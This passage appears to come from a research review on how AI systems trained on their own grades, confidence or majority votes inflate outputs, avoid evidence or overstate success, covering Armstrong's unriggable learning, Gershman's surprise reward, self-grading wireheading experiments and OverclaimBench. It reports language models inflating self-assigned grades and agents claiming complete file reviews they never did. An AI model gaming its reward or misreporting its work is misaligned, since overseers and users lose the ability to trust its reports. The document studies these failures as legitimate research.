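The agent can behave this way because its official belief leaves out something it can predict. When both parents would say "doctor", asking is certain to raise the official probability of medicine from one half to 1. Under the average-belief rule, a reasoner that could foresee this would already be certain of medicine and would gain nothing by staying silent. A self-grading system's grade would also leave out something the system could predict if it stayed at 0.7 until the system ran a test, even though the system could tell that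 the test would fail.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process unriggable if the agent's actions cannot change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. They show that the agent's expected reward function is then a martingale, so their remedy applies the average-belief rule to beliefs about what the agent should pursue. They also prove that an agent with an unriggable process never chooses a course of action that is certain to be worse under every reward function it might learn, whereas the ordinary agent does so when it makes the pointless trip.

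The average-belief rule is not always enough, because it fixes how often an agent ends up with each goal but not the circumstances in which it gets each one. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent should try to win with whichever colour it gets. Before the toss, the agent can reverse its instructions so that it will be rewarded when its opponent wins. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white victory is one half whether or not it does this, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent will reverse its instructions.

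Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not alter. To show how this can be achieved, they imagine an agent told to maximise whatever reward someone will have written in an envelope in an hour's time. That agent can write the message itself. It would gain nothing by doing so if it were told instead to maximise the reward that someone *would have* written there if nobody had switched the agent on. The comparison agent in their experiment worked this way, because the mother's hypothetical answer was the same whether or not the agent went to hear it.

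This solution requires the designers to decide in advance what counts as asking and whose answers count. Armstrong and colleagues expect that the learning process will almost always be riggable if people can change it while the agent is running.

### A reward for pleasant surprises

Another approach is to reward a system for doing better than it expected, so that an inflated expectation works against it. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes this as a way for agents to choose their own goals. Many learning algorithms keep an estimate of the value of each situation and measure the surprise at each step, called the prediction error:

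prediction error = reward now + γ × estimated value of the next situation − estimated value of the present situation.

Here γ is a number below 1 that discounts the future. Gershman's agent tries to maximise the expected sum of these errors, also discounted by γ. Each later estimate appears twice in the sum, once as the next situation and once as the present one, and the two cancel. What remains is

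expected prediction error = true value − estimated value.

Rewarding each change in a learned value estimate cancels out mistaken rises for the same reason. The formula works only if the estimates stay fixed or change slowly while the agent adds up the errors.

An agent with this objective stops pursuing a goal once it can predict its success. A reward-maximising agent might stay at the end of a maze collecting the same prize for ever, but Gershman's agent would find no more surprise there and move on. This is the proposal's main appeal for systems meant to keep learning new things.

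Gershman also uses the formula to explain information avoidance. If an agent's estimate is too optimistic, its expected prediction error is negative, so it should avoid evidence that might correct the estimate. Suppose there is no discounting and the coding system estimates its chance of success at 0.9 when the true chance is 0.7. If it never finds out whether the code works, its prediction error is zero. If it runs the test and tries to repair any failure, succeeding with probability r, its expected prediction error is 0.7 + 0.3r − 0.9, which is negative if r is below two thirds. If r is one half, the system therefore avoids a test that would raise its true chance of success from 70% to 85%.

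This conclusion holds only if the system can stay ignorant permanently. If the result will come out eventually, skipping the test has an expected surprise of −0.2, and testing is better for any r above 0. Delaying the news makes no difference under the formula, because the total depends only on the true value and the initial estimate. This contradicts Gershman's suggestion that agents should put off unpleasant surprises for as long as possible.

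Avoidance arises more naturally when the agent chooses between goals. Suppose it estimates one task's value at 0.9 when the true value is 0.7, and another's at 0.2 when the true value is 0.3. The expected surprises (true value minus estimate) are −0.2 and +0.1, so it chooses the less valuable task. It then gets no evidence about the task it overrates, so its estimate of that task stays too high.

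The evidence from people only partly fits this account. Gershman cites Eil and Rao's finding that people avoid feedback after a disappointing hint, and also cites the low rate of testing for Huntington disease among people who underestimate their risk. But in the corrected Huntington figures, people with few symptoms judged their risk accurately. Their expected prediction error would be zero, so on this account they would have no reason to refuse the test.

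Gershman explains the opposite behaviour, curiosity, by pessimism. In a 1974 experiment, pigeons preferred an option that gave food half the time to one that always gave food, as long as coloured lights signalled early whether food was coming. If the pigeons underestimated the value of the uncertain option, choosing it would bring pleasant surprises on average. This is possible, but an account that explains avoidance by optimism and curiosity by pessimism could fit either result unless researchers measure the estimates separately.

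### Does rewarding surprise prevent self-deception?

Gershman argues that this objective is hard to game by self-deception. An agent that could choose its own rewards might make every situation highly rewarding, but its estimates would soon rise to match and the surprises would stop. It might instead keep its estimates inaccurate by learning slowly, but this would lead to worse decisions and lower its true value.

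The first part of the argument works for an agent that cares only about surprise. Such an agent has a weakness, however, because once its estimates are accurate it has no reason to prefer good situations to bad ones. Gershman therefore also considers a blend that gives weight α to true value and 1 − α to surprise, which simplifies to

true value − (1 − α) × estimated value.

Suppose the agent makes every situation worth 10 by its own standard, and its estimate also rises to 10. With α at 0, its reward is 0. With α at 0.2, its reward is 10 − 0.8 × 10 = 2, so a permanent delusion is rewarded after all. Gershman acknowledges something like this in a note suggesting that differences in α might explain why some people are more prone to self-deception than others.

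The second part of the argument is weaker, because the agent can also gain from expecting too little. If the code has a 0.7 chance of working, the agent's expected surprise is 0 when it estimates 0.7 and 0.4 when it estimates 0.3. Poor estimates may lead to poor decisions, as Gershman says, but the loss has to be large to outweigh this gain. Even if the low estimate cut the true chance of success to 0.6, the expected surprise would still be 0.3.

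Rewarding surprise is not a proper scoring rule. If the system could simply state an estimate b, its expected reward would be p − b, so it would do best to state 0 whatever the value of p. Rewarding the believed chance of success would instead encourage it to overstate that chance. The squared-error score penalises both overstatement and understatement.

*Optimal Choice and Beliefs with Ex Ante Savoring and Ex Post Disappointment* presents an economic model in which people weigh the pleasure of high hopes against the disappointment that Chen also described. Gershman's agent is rewarded only for surprise. It gets nothing from looking forward to success, so that pleasure can't limit its pessimism.

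Freezing the estimate stops the agent from lowering it during a task, and the learning algorithm adjusts it to make it more accurate. Any protection against the agent keeping its estimate too low comes from these two features, which may fail if the agent can influence the data the estimate learns from. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time but expects to succeed 30% gets an average surprise of 0.4 per job. If it looked at its own record, its estimate would rise and the average surprise would fall to zero. An agent that planned far enough ahead would therefore have a reason to avoid evidence that it was doing well.

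## Experiments that train models on their own grades and confidence

Inflated estimates were a problem in reinforcement learning long before language models were trained on their own grades. Many algorithms learn the value of a situation partly from their own estimate of the next situation's value, assuming that the agent will take whichever action looks best. Suppose there are two actions, both worth 0, and each estimate is independently wrong by +1 or −1 with equal probability. At least one estimate is too high three times in four, so the higher one averages 0.5. The algorithm uses this inflated value to update its estimate of the previous situation, which spreads the error backward.

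In 2010 Hado van Hasselt proposed learning two separate estimates, one to pick the action and the other to value it. In the example, the second estimate averages 0 whichever action the first picks. In 2018 Scott Fujimoto and colleagues found that the problem persisted in systems where one neural network acts and another values its actions, so they used the lower of two value estimates. Developers still use such pairs of networks in areas like robot control. For language models, many now use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which doesn't need a learned value estimate. It samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

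The old drift was inflated belief in a clear sense, because the agents used the estimates to choose their actions, but nothing rewarded them for optimism. When training rewards a high self-assessment, a model might learn to skip checks that could lower that assessment, which would be avoided evidence. The model's estimate of its own success might rise however researchers measured it, and change what the model does next, which would be inflated belief. Or the model might only learn to write whatever the reward counts as success, which would be inflated output.

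### A model that marks its own work

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, the self-grading experiment from the first section, David Africa and Hans Ethan Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. The outside score for a summary was ROUGE, which measures how much its wording overlaps with a reference summary.

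Africa and Ting compared three conditions. In the control condition, the model did the task and received the outside score as its reward. In the "honest" condition, it also graded its answer, but the reward was still the outside score. In the self-grade condition, the model's grade was the reward. The last two conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them should come from which score was used as the reward.

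Before the experiment, they prove a lemma about an agent that can always take an action that sets its observed reward to the maximum of 1. Working on the task honestly earns at most r, which is below 1. Future rewards count for less by a factor γ per step, so an agent that always sets its own reward gets

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

If it works honestly for one step and then does as well as possible, it gets at most r + γ/(1 − γ). Setting the reward gives at least 1 − r more, so it is always better. For example, with γ at 0.9 and r at 0.7, setting the reward gives 10, while working honestly for the first step gives at most 9.7.

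The lemma explains why a model should give itself full marks, but not why its work should get worse, since good and bad summaries earn the same reward if both get full marks. Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

Llama did much worse on summaries. Its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. One likely reason is that each update covered both the answer and the grade, so if a bad summary came before a high grade, training made the bad summary more likely too. The update also depended on how far the reward exceeded its recent average, so once nearly every grade was close to 1, little difference remained to learn from.

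Grade inflation on summaries was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when the grade did not affect the reward. The incentive therefore added about 0.37. Some of that increase may come from worse summaries, because inflation rises when accuracy falls, even if the grades stay the same.

The remaining 0.55 can be explained without an incentive. In the honest condition, an accurate grade earned no more than an inaccurate one, so training did nothing to correct any overconfidence the model started with. ROUGE also gives a low score to a good summary that uses different words, so even a fair grade can look inflated. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, inflation in the honest condition was close to zero or negative.

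Africa and Ting conclude that self-grading does the most damage on ambiguous tasks, since it produced inflation of only about 0.20 on film reviews. This comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because inflation cannot exceed 1 minus accuracy. A model that classified 80% of the reviews correctly and always gave itself full marks would also have inflation of 0.20.

The experiment is good evidence of inflated output, but it does not test for avoided evidence, because the models had no check they could run or skip. Africa and Ting also measured the models' estimates of their own success only through the grade, so the models may have learned to write a high number without changing those estimates. The scale was small, with 500 rounds of training on 100 examples per task. Africa and Ting note that larger models might resist inflating their grades or do it more subtly. They also warn that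 a model aware of its situation might inflate grades that do not affect its reward, for example to influence whether developers deploy it.

### Rewards for confidence and agreement

Most research on training without correct answers uses rewards that are less direct than a grade. One kind pays the model for confidence. A common version is the average log-probability of the tokens in a response:

reward = (1/T) × sum over the T tokens of ln(probability the model gave that token).

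If a response has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, its reward is (−0.105 − 0.693)/2, or about −0.40. If both had a probability of 0.9, the reward would be about −0.11.

The other kind pays for agreement. Under the majority voting described earlier, each of N responses to a question receives

reward = 1 if its final answer is the most common of the N answers, and 0 otherwise.

A model can raise its average log-probability just by repeating itself. Suppose ten tokens each have a probability of 0.5, for an average of −0.69. If the model adds 100 repetitive tokens with a probability of 0.99 each, the average rises to about −0.07. A reward that multiplies the probabilities instead favours very short answers, because ten tokens at 0.9 multiply to 0.35 and a hundred to less than 0.0001.

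He and colleagues observed both failures when they trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with five rewards of these kinds. The multiplied probability led to very short answers, and two entropy-based rewards led to repetition. Training failed more slowly with majority voting and with a fifth reward, which measures how far the model's predictions are from giving every token equal probability.

### Early gains and later collapse

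These runs used about 17,000 maths problems for training and problems from mathematics competitions for testing. At first, training on majority votes worked as well as training on the correct answers, or better. Later, the vote reward kept rising while test accuracy fell. He and colleagues varied four training settings across the five rewards, and performance eventually fell with nearly every combination. Even when they combined the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

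Their explanation is the sharpening described earlier. If the model starts out giving the right answer to a question 60% of the time, repeated updates raise its accuracy on that question to nearly 100%. If it starts out giving the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, its accuracy falls to nearly zero.

He and his colleagues tested this by training a model separately on each of 25 problems with a confidence reward. In 22 cases, the model's top answer stayed right or wrong as before, and the model only became more confident in it. The top answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

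Sharpening explains the early gains better than the collapse. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time on three quarters of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest, and otherwise gives the same wrong answer to a given question each time. Its average accuracy starts at 55%. If sharpening acted on each question independently, accuracy would rise to 75% and stay there. Something else must make the model start missing questions on which it originally favoured the right answer.

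He and colleagues kept the number of updates at 600 and varied the number of training problems. The model collapsed with 512 or more problems, but not with 32 or 128. The pattern held when they repeated the runs at 32, 128 and 512 problems with three random seeds. After 600 updates, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model was about twice as large with 512 problems as with 32. They suggest that training on a small set changes only the model's answers to those problems, while training on a large one changes its general behaviour.

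In an extreme case, the researchers chose 32 problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong. The model became certain of its wrong answers, as expected, but its scores still improved on two of the competitions. Making a model more decisive can help on other questions where its favoured answer is right.

Even a large rise in agreement among a model's answers does not show that its belief is inflated. Someone who thinks an answer has a 60% chance of being right, and is paid only for right answers, should give that answer every time. Their answers would agree perfectly, but their confidence would still be 60%. A model whose answers agree more often may likewise have become more decisive without becoming more confident. Researchers would need a separate measure of its confidence to tell the difference.

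### Why many problems collapse together

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains the effect of training-set size with a model of questions that share parameters. Each question has two possible answers, "yes" and "no", and the system answers "yes" with probability p. It answers three times, and each answer that agrees with the majority earns a reward of 1. On average, one update pushes the log-odds of "yes" in proportion to

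p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

At p = 0.6, this is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.048. Going through the possible votes gives the same number. All three answers are "yes" 21.6% of the time, which pushes the log-odds up by 0.4. All three are "no" 6.4% of the time, which pushes them down by 0.6. When the vote is two to one, the upward and downward pushes cancel on average, so the total is 0.216 × 0.4 − 0.064 × 0.6 = 0.048.

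This calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so the system becomes more accurate if "yes" is right and less accurate, at the same rate, if "no" is right. At p = 0.4 the push is −0.048, so the system moves towards "no" regardless of which answer is correct.

So far this is only sharpening. Ding then adds a parameter that affects every question in the same direction, such as a general tendency to say "yes". Training on each question pushes this parameter towards the answer the model currently favours for that question. The table shows two questions on which the model favours opposite answers, before and after a small random shift towards "yes" on both.

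| Chance of "yes" on the two questions | Push from the first | Push from the second | Total push on the shared parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 0.048 | −0.048 | 0 |
| 62% and 42% | 0.057 | −0.039 | 0.018 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.072 | −0.072 | 0 |
| 92% and 12% | 0.062 | −0.080 | −0.018 |

A small shift towards "yes" creates a further push towards "yes" when the system is unsure about both questions (probabilities between about 21% and 79%), but a push back when it is already confident about both.

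The outcome of training therefore depends on which grows faster, the system's confidence in its answer to each question or the shared tendency. Confidence in an answer protects it from the shared tendency. But with N questions, each one gets only 1/N of the training, while the shared parameter is trained on all of them. A larger training set therefore keeps the system unsure of its individual answers for longer, which gives the shared tendency more time to grow. If it grows enough, the system gives the same answer to every question. The votes are then unanimous, so the reward is perfect, but accuracy is no better than chance.

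Let λ be how strongly the shared parameter affects each question. In Ding's simulations, collapse became likely at about

N = 2.6 / (λ² × ln(largest possible push / starting push)).

The largest possible push is about 0.096. If λ is 0.1 and the questions start at probabilities of about 62% or 38%, the starting push is 0.058 and the formula gives a critical number of about 500 questions, compared with 536 in the simulations. These figures are close to the 512 problems at which He and colleagues saw collapse, but only because of the value of λ. When Ding lowered λ from 0.28 to 0.035, the critical number rose from 60 to 5,750.

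Ding also trained a small neural network to say whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. When trained without correct answers, the ordinary network often learned to give the same answer to every problem, and it did so more often with more training problems. A version whose structure removed the shared tendency never did this. Adding the tendency back made the failure return, which is strong evidence that the shared tendency causes it in this network.

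Collapse was harder to predict. Predictions based on the starting network were correct in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. One network that should have been safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. A bonus for keeping the two answers balanced stopped the network from always giving the same answer, but its accuracy still fell to chance because it settled on another pattern unrelated to the task. Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so the theory is a plausible explanation of He and colleagues' results but still needs a direct test.

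The failure in Ding's model is inflated output. The system has no estimate of its success apart from the probabilities of its answers, and it cannot choose whether to hold the vote.

### When wrong votes do little harm

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that voting can help even when many votes are wrong, because errors on different questions mostly cancel out. A training update changes parameters that all questions share, and each question contributes less than 1% of the change in its own answers. In one batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, but the combined update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them.

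To test the argument, Wilson and colleagues started with rewards based on correct answers and reversed some of them. They compared the direction of the resulting update with that of the original update. A score of 1 means the directions are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative score means they are opposed. Sampling error can push the estimates slightly above 1.

| Share of rewards reversed | Reversed at random | Reversed by a rule based on length |
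|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random errors hardly changed the direction, but the same number of errors could reverse it if they all favoured responses of a certain length. Majority voting scored 0.997, so its errors behaved like random ones. This agrees with Ding's theory that errors do the most damage when they push in the same direction across many questions.

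Training on correct answers still produced a better model than majority-vote training. Wilson and colleagues took a vote among 64 answers to each of 500 test problems. The vote was right on 74.7% of the problems before training, 77.2% after 20 steps of majority-vote training, and 84.5% after 20 steps of training on correct answers. Accuracy on a single answer rose by similar amounts, 24 points with majority-vote training and 26 with training on correct answers. Majority-vote training had mostly taught the model to give, on its first try, the answer that would already have won a vote.

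Grade inflation, measured as the vote reward minus accuracy, grew from 0.09 to 0.15 in the majority-vote run and stayed at 0.09 to 0.10 in the other run. Over the nine steps that Wilson and colleagues examined, the errors added up slightly faster than independent errors would. The runs were too short to show whether this would eventually cause a collapse.

*TRUER* (2026) describes a "lucky hit" effect, which is another reason wrong votes can be tolerable at first. Suppose the right answer is 15, and a model answers 12 twice, 15 once and seven other numbers once each. The vote wrongly picks 12, but the seven other numbers still get a reward of 0, so seven of the ten rewards are correct. If the model later answers 12 nine times and 15 once, all ten rewards are wrong.

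The protection therefore disappears as the model's answers converge. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an example with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on hard competition problems. Almost all the votes were wrong from the start, and during training the share of answers matching the vote rose towards 100% while accuracy fell to zero.

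Such training destroys useful evidence. Before training, when a model gives different answers to the same question, the disagreement shows that some of them are wrong. Once the model always gives the same answer, neither it nor anyone else has this sign of error. This differs from avoiding evidence, because the developer decides how many answers to sample and the model cannot decline.

### Changes in the answer and changes in the reasoning

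*Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a collapsed model reasons its way to a bad answer or just writes a popular answer at the end. During majority-vote training, the tokens that give the final answer moved rapidly away from the original model's choices, while the reasoning before them changed much more slowly. Eventually the model gave the same final answer to whole batches of different problems.

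Ye and colleagues then stopped training from directly changing the answer tokens, but still based the reward on agreement between answers. The model could now increase its reward only by changing its reasoning or formatting, and it did not collapse. Training also stayed stable when they applied a quarter of the usual update to the answer tokens. At half, the model slowly got worse, and at three quarters it collapsed quickly.

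Combined with some changes to the reward, this method brought a 7-billion-parameter model to an average of 43.3% across nine tests. Training on correct answers gave 43.9%, and ordinary majority voting peaked at 41.4% before collapsing. These results are the most direct evidence that the collapse under majority voting comes from inflated output, in which the model learns to write the answer that will win the vote. Preventing the model from doing this was enough to prevent the collapse.

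Confidence rewards affect the reasoning more. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write programs and compared four confidence rewards with a reward for passing tests. One confidence reward briefly performed best, with 16.6% of programs correct after 30 steps. The test-based reward reached 15.4% after 100 steps, by which time the confidence-trained models had levelled off or got worse. One fell to 9.3% by step 200.

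By step 100, responses had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 under the confidence rewards, but only to about 5,300 under the test-based reward. Words associated with reasoning also became less than half as common under the confidence rewards. Zhang and colleagues found a similar drop in "but" and "wait".

Writing out less reasoning looks more like avoiding evidence than anything in the majority-vote experiments does, since it gives a model fewer chances to notice a mistake. But the models had no separate check that they could decline. Shorter responses also earned higher confidence scores regardless of the problem's difficulty, so the models could have learned to write less without learning to avoid bad news. Offering them a separate check of fixed length would help show whether they were avoiding bad news or only writing less.

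Jin and colleagues also come closest to showing inflated belief. After training on a confidence reward, the model's confidence was higher for correct and incorrect programs alike, and it distinguished between them less well than after training on tests. If token probabilities fairly measure what the model expects, it had become overconfident. But they may not, because short, repetitive text is easy to predict, so its tokens have high probabilities even if the program is unlikely to work.

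The damage became harder to undo as confidence training continued. Jin and colleagues took models from different points in that training and trained them for 40 more steps on real tests. Under the confidence reward that later led to the largest decline, a model from step 50 recovered to 15.1%, almost the same as a model trained on tests from the beginning, but a model from step 105 reached only 12.0%. They also found that training on just 279 problems slowed the decline but did not prevent it, so He and colleagues' safe range of 128 or fewer problems may not apply to other tasks and rewards.

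### Adding checks and correct answers

A self-assessment can be more reliable when checking an answer is easier than finding it. In a study by He and colleagues, the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. Making 22 from 3, 5 and 7 takes some searching, but checking that 3 × 5 + 7 = 22 is quick. The model proposed a solution, then answered a second prompt asking whether the solution was correct, and its verdict became the reward.

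This worked much better than a confidence reward. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the model found solutions that passed its own check but were wrong. Their accuracy then recovered, and the share of puzzles solved correctly kept rising. A version of the model already trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. A version without that training succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts that He and colleagues tried.

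He and colleagues class this as an external reward, like one from running a program or using a proof checker. But the model was still judging itself, so the result suggests self-assessment rewards can work if the assessment includes a real, easy check. The experiment does not show that the model would choose to check, because the developers ran the second prompt every time.

Correct answers for some of the questions can also help. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three models by majority vote and saw the usual rise and fall. Training became stable when they removed the questions with wrong votes, which supports the view that wrong votes caused the collapse. This was only a diagnostic test, because it required knowing all the correct answers.

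When correct answers are available for only some questions, the choice of questions matters. Wang and colleagues measured how much the correct answer would change the training signal for each question. If five of a model's eight responses agree on a wrong answer and the other three are right, the correct answer reverses the signal. If all eight are wrong, it only cancels the signal, so the measured change is half as large. Using correct answers on the questions with the largest changes helped most. Training still collapsed with the other selection methods they compared, including random selection.

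Calculating this measure requires the correct answer, so their practical method trains small classifiers to predict the measure instead. The classifiers also identify questions whose votes are probably right, and the method drops the rest. With correct answers for 20% of the questions, the method consistently beat majority voting and came much closer to the performance of training on all the correct answers.

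Developers have begun to build such mixtures into their tools. *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can choose which questions people should label, create temporary labels for the others, and revise or discard those that later look unreliable. On standard reasoning tests, one configuration used 10% of the correct answers and did better than a model trained on all of them. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes another method, which detects when correct answers are disappearing from the vote and intervenes before a wrong majority takes over, because once a model gives the same wrong answer every time, there are no better answers left to reward.

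## Whether language models avoid evidence or overstate their success

The models trained on their own grades and confidence had no separate check that they could skip, but agents have many. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, reading files, running commands and using other tools. Suppose a developer asks one to review 60 files for security problems. The agent might leave 20 files unopened, open all 60 but overlook the dangerous line in one, or open 40 and report that it read 60.

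Of these failures, only leaving files unopened could be a way of avoiding evidence. An agent that overlooks the dangerous line has the evidence but misjudges it. An agent that reports 60 files after opening 40 may have an accurate count, so its false report does not show a false belief. The studies below test models much as people use them, so they show what ordinary training produces, whatever mixture of rewards it used.

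### A test of wilful ignorance

Many people choose not to click a button that would give them free information when that information might oblige them to give up money. If language models avoid information in the same way, they should look for it less often when finding it would create a duty. Tafveez (2026) tests this prediction in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* with a benchmark called SAFE.

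In one scenario, the model plays a clinical director who must decide whether to launch an emergency triage system. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failure after launch loses 150, and a delay or cancellation earns 0. Before launching, the model can inspect a safety report or skip it. Tafveez varied the field of work, the chance that the report contains a problem (10%, 40% or 70%), how serious such problems usually are, how much the model gives up by inspecting it, and whether the prompt offers a named report or only a pile of old records. These combinations make 900 scenarios, and four models each faced every scenario five times.

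A smaller experiment with 50 scenarios separated the price of looking from the duty that looking might create.

| Share of runs in which the model looked | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, named report on offer | 96% | 72% | 68% | 48% |
| Looking is free and creates no duty | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Looking is free, but problems must be fixed, which may delay or cancel the launch | 100% | 90% | 100% | 40% |
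| Looking costs 60 points and creates no duty | 72% | 32% | 33% | 18% |

When the prompt kept the duty but no longer mentioned delay or cancellation, o3 looked in 86% of runs and Sonnet 4.6 in 96%. Most of the deterrent was therefore the threat to the 100 points. When models lost 60 points for looking and the prompt didn't mention cancellation, a duty to fix problems made two models look more often, whereas wilful ignorance predicts that they would look less often. GPT-5.5 went from 33% to 47% and Opus 4.8 from 72% to 92%. Tafveez suggests that the duty may make inspection seem like a required procedure.

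o3 is a partial exception. Tafveez took cases in which a model had skipped the evidence and removed the duty from the prompt. o3 then looked in 64% of its 25 cases, compared with 8% of 25 for Sonnet 4.6 and none of 23 for GPT-5.5.

### What point-scored prompts can show

Refusing to pay 60 points for a report is not information avoidance, because the report isn't free. It may not even be a mistake. Let q be the chance that the report reveals a problem, and suppose that any such problem would make the launch fail. Launching without looking is worth 100(1 − q) − 150q points on average. Looking, and cancelling if there is a problem, is worth 100(1 − q) minus the price. The gain from looking is therefore

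150q − price.

The report is worth 15 points at a probability of 10%, 60 at 40%, and 105 at 70%. A model that maximizes only points should give up 60 points for the report at 70% but not at 10%.

If the only possible problem is a mislabelled setting that harms nobody, the model should launch whatever the report contains, so reading the report has no value, however likely the problem is. It therefore makes sense that o3 inspected the report much more often when the likely problems were severe (89% of runs) than when they were negligible (15%).

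The same arithmetic weakens one of Tafveez's conclusions, that the models give too little weight to probability. Raising the chance of a problem from 10% to 70% increased inspection by 13 to 21 percentage points in the three models that did not already inspect almost every time. Suppose two of the four levels of seriousness would justify cancelling, and prices are 0, 10, 30 and 60 points. Leaving out ties, a model that only maximized points would inspect in 25% of scenarios at the lower probability and 50% at the higher, a rise of 25 percentage points, which is not far above what the three models showed.

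A threat of cancellation also means that reading a free report can lower a model's expected score. If every problem found led to cancellation, and none would have made the launch fail, reading the report would lower the score by 100q points on average, or 40 points when q is 40%. A model that declines to read it under those conditions resembles the union leader who would rather not know what members would accept. Even in the prompts that mention only a duty, a delayed launch earns nothing, so o3's drop from 100% to 86% may have the same cause.

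SAFE has a more basic limit as a test of belief-dependent preferences. The points are part of a story, and nothing happens to the model when it earns them. The evidence also concerns a product in the story, so looking at it cannot lower the model's assessment of its own work. The experiment does show how models handle a stated trade-off when the prompt explicitly offers them a chance to see the evidence.

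None of the models gave being better off not knowing as a reason for skipping an inspection, but their explanations don't reliably show why they skipped. In selected cases, Tafveez replaced the pile of old records with a possible named report, a change that added no information about the risk. This turned 48% to 80% of skips into inspections, depending on the model, yet the change appeared in only 20% to 68% of the models' new explanations. All four models inspected every time when inspection was free and created no duty, as Good's theorem implies they should, which is better evidence against a general preference for ignorance.

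### Finding something useful and ignoring it

Models in SAFE usually acted sensibly on what they found, cancelling the launch in 88% to 100% of cases where a finding called for it. But the prompt described the finding in plain words, whereas an agent in a long task has to notice for itself that something matters.

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put complete solutions where agents would come across them. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks done by typing commands, the solution was a file in the working folder. Agents saw that it was there in 79% to 81% of runs but opened or used it in only 37% to 50%. On AppWorld, which involves everyday jobs such as managing email and calendars, the help text described a command that would return the complete solution. The open model gpt-oss-120b displayed this text in 98% of runs but used the command in only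 0.5%.

A reluctance to cheat is probably not the main reason agents leave such a file alone. On Terminal-Bench, agents used the solutions most when told to investigate every file they discovered, and that instruction also gave the best results on the original tasks, which had no solutions to copy. When Engländer and colleagues raised gpt-oss-120b's reasoning from low to high, its use of the Terminal-Bench solutions rose from 11% to 37%. Taking away a special editing tool, so that agents had to work through basic commands, roughly doubled the use of solutions on a set of software repairs.

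Training also affected how often models used the solution command. Engländer and colleagues trained one model on AppWorld tasks and another on a broader set of command-line tasks. The first solved more AppWorld tasks on a single try (44% compared with 35%) but used the solution command in fewer runs (3.7% compared with 6.3%). It seems to have learned a routine that usually works and followed it even when a better option was available.

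The information these agents ignored was good news that would have let them finish at once, so they had no unpleasant belief to avoid. An agent that ignores a failed test may also be inattentive. A researcher who suspects avoidance should therefore first measure how often the agent ignores equally relevant good news.

### Reports of work that the agent did not do

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compares what agents say they did with records of what they did. Its test, OverclaimBench, consists of five file-review jobs, such as checking a billing service for security problems or vetting a set of mathematical proofs. Each collection of files is small enough for every model to take in at once. The instructions put no pressure on the agent to mislead anyone, and they ask it to say how it scoped its review.

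Smyth and colleagues count a file as read if even one line found only in that file appears in the agent's tool results. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs by 12 models. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent misled the user, either by claiming a complete review or by not mentioning the gap. The table gives results for five of the models and the total.

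| Model | Left files unread | Of those runs: admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 18% | 9% | 74% |
| All 12 models | 67.9% | 19.6% | 27.5% | 52.8% |

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files to find out whether the gaps mattered. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, while agents that had read something from every file missed 32%. Not having the evidence was a much bigger problem than misjudging it. Agents reported a defect 83% of the time when the lines needed to identify it had appeared in their tool results, but only 2% of the time when some or all of those lines were missing.

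Many agents can delegate parts of a job to copies of themselves. In another 1,200 runs with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade delegation. Requiring it made complete reviews more common, but among the reviews that were still incomplete, 83% to 100% misled the user, depending on the model. An agent that delegates may lack information about what its copies skipped, but misleading reports were also common when agents worked alone and had the record of the work available.

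These rates should not be applied to all agent work. Smyth and colleagues used only five jobs and designed them to be demanding because smaller collections did not reliably produce the behaviour.

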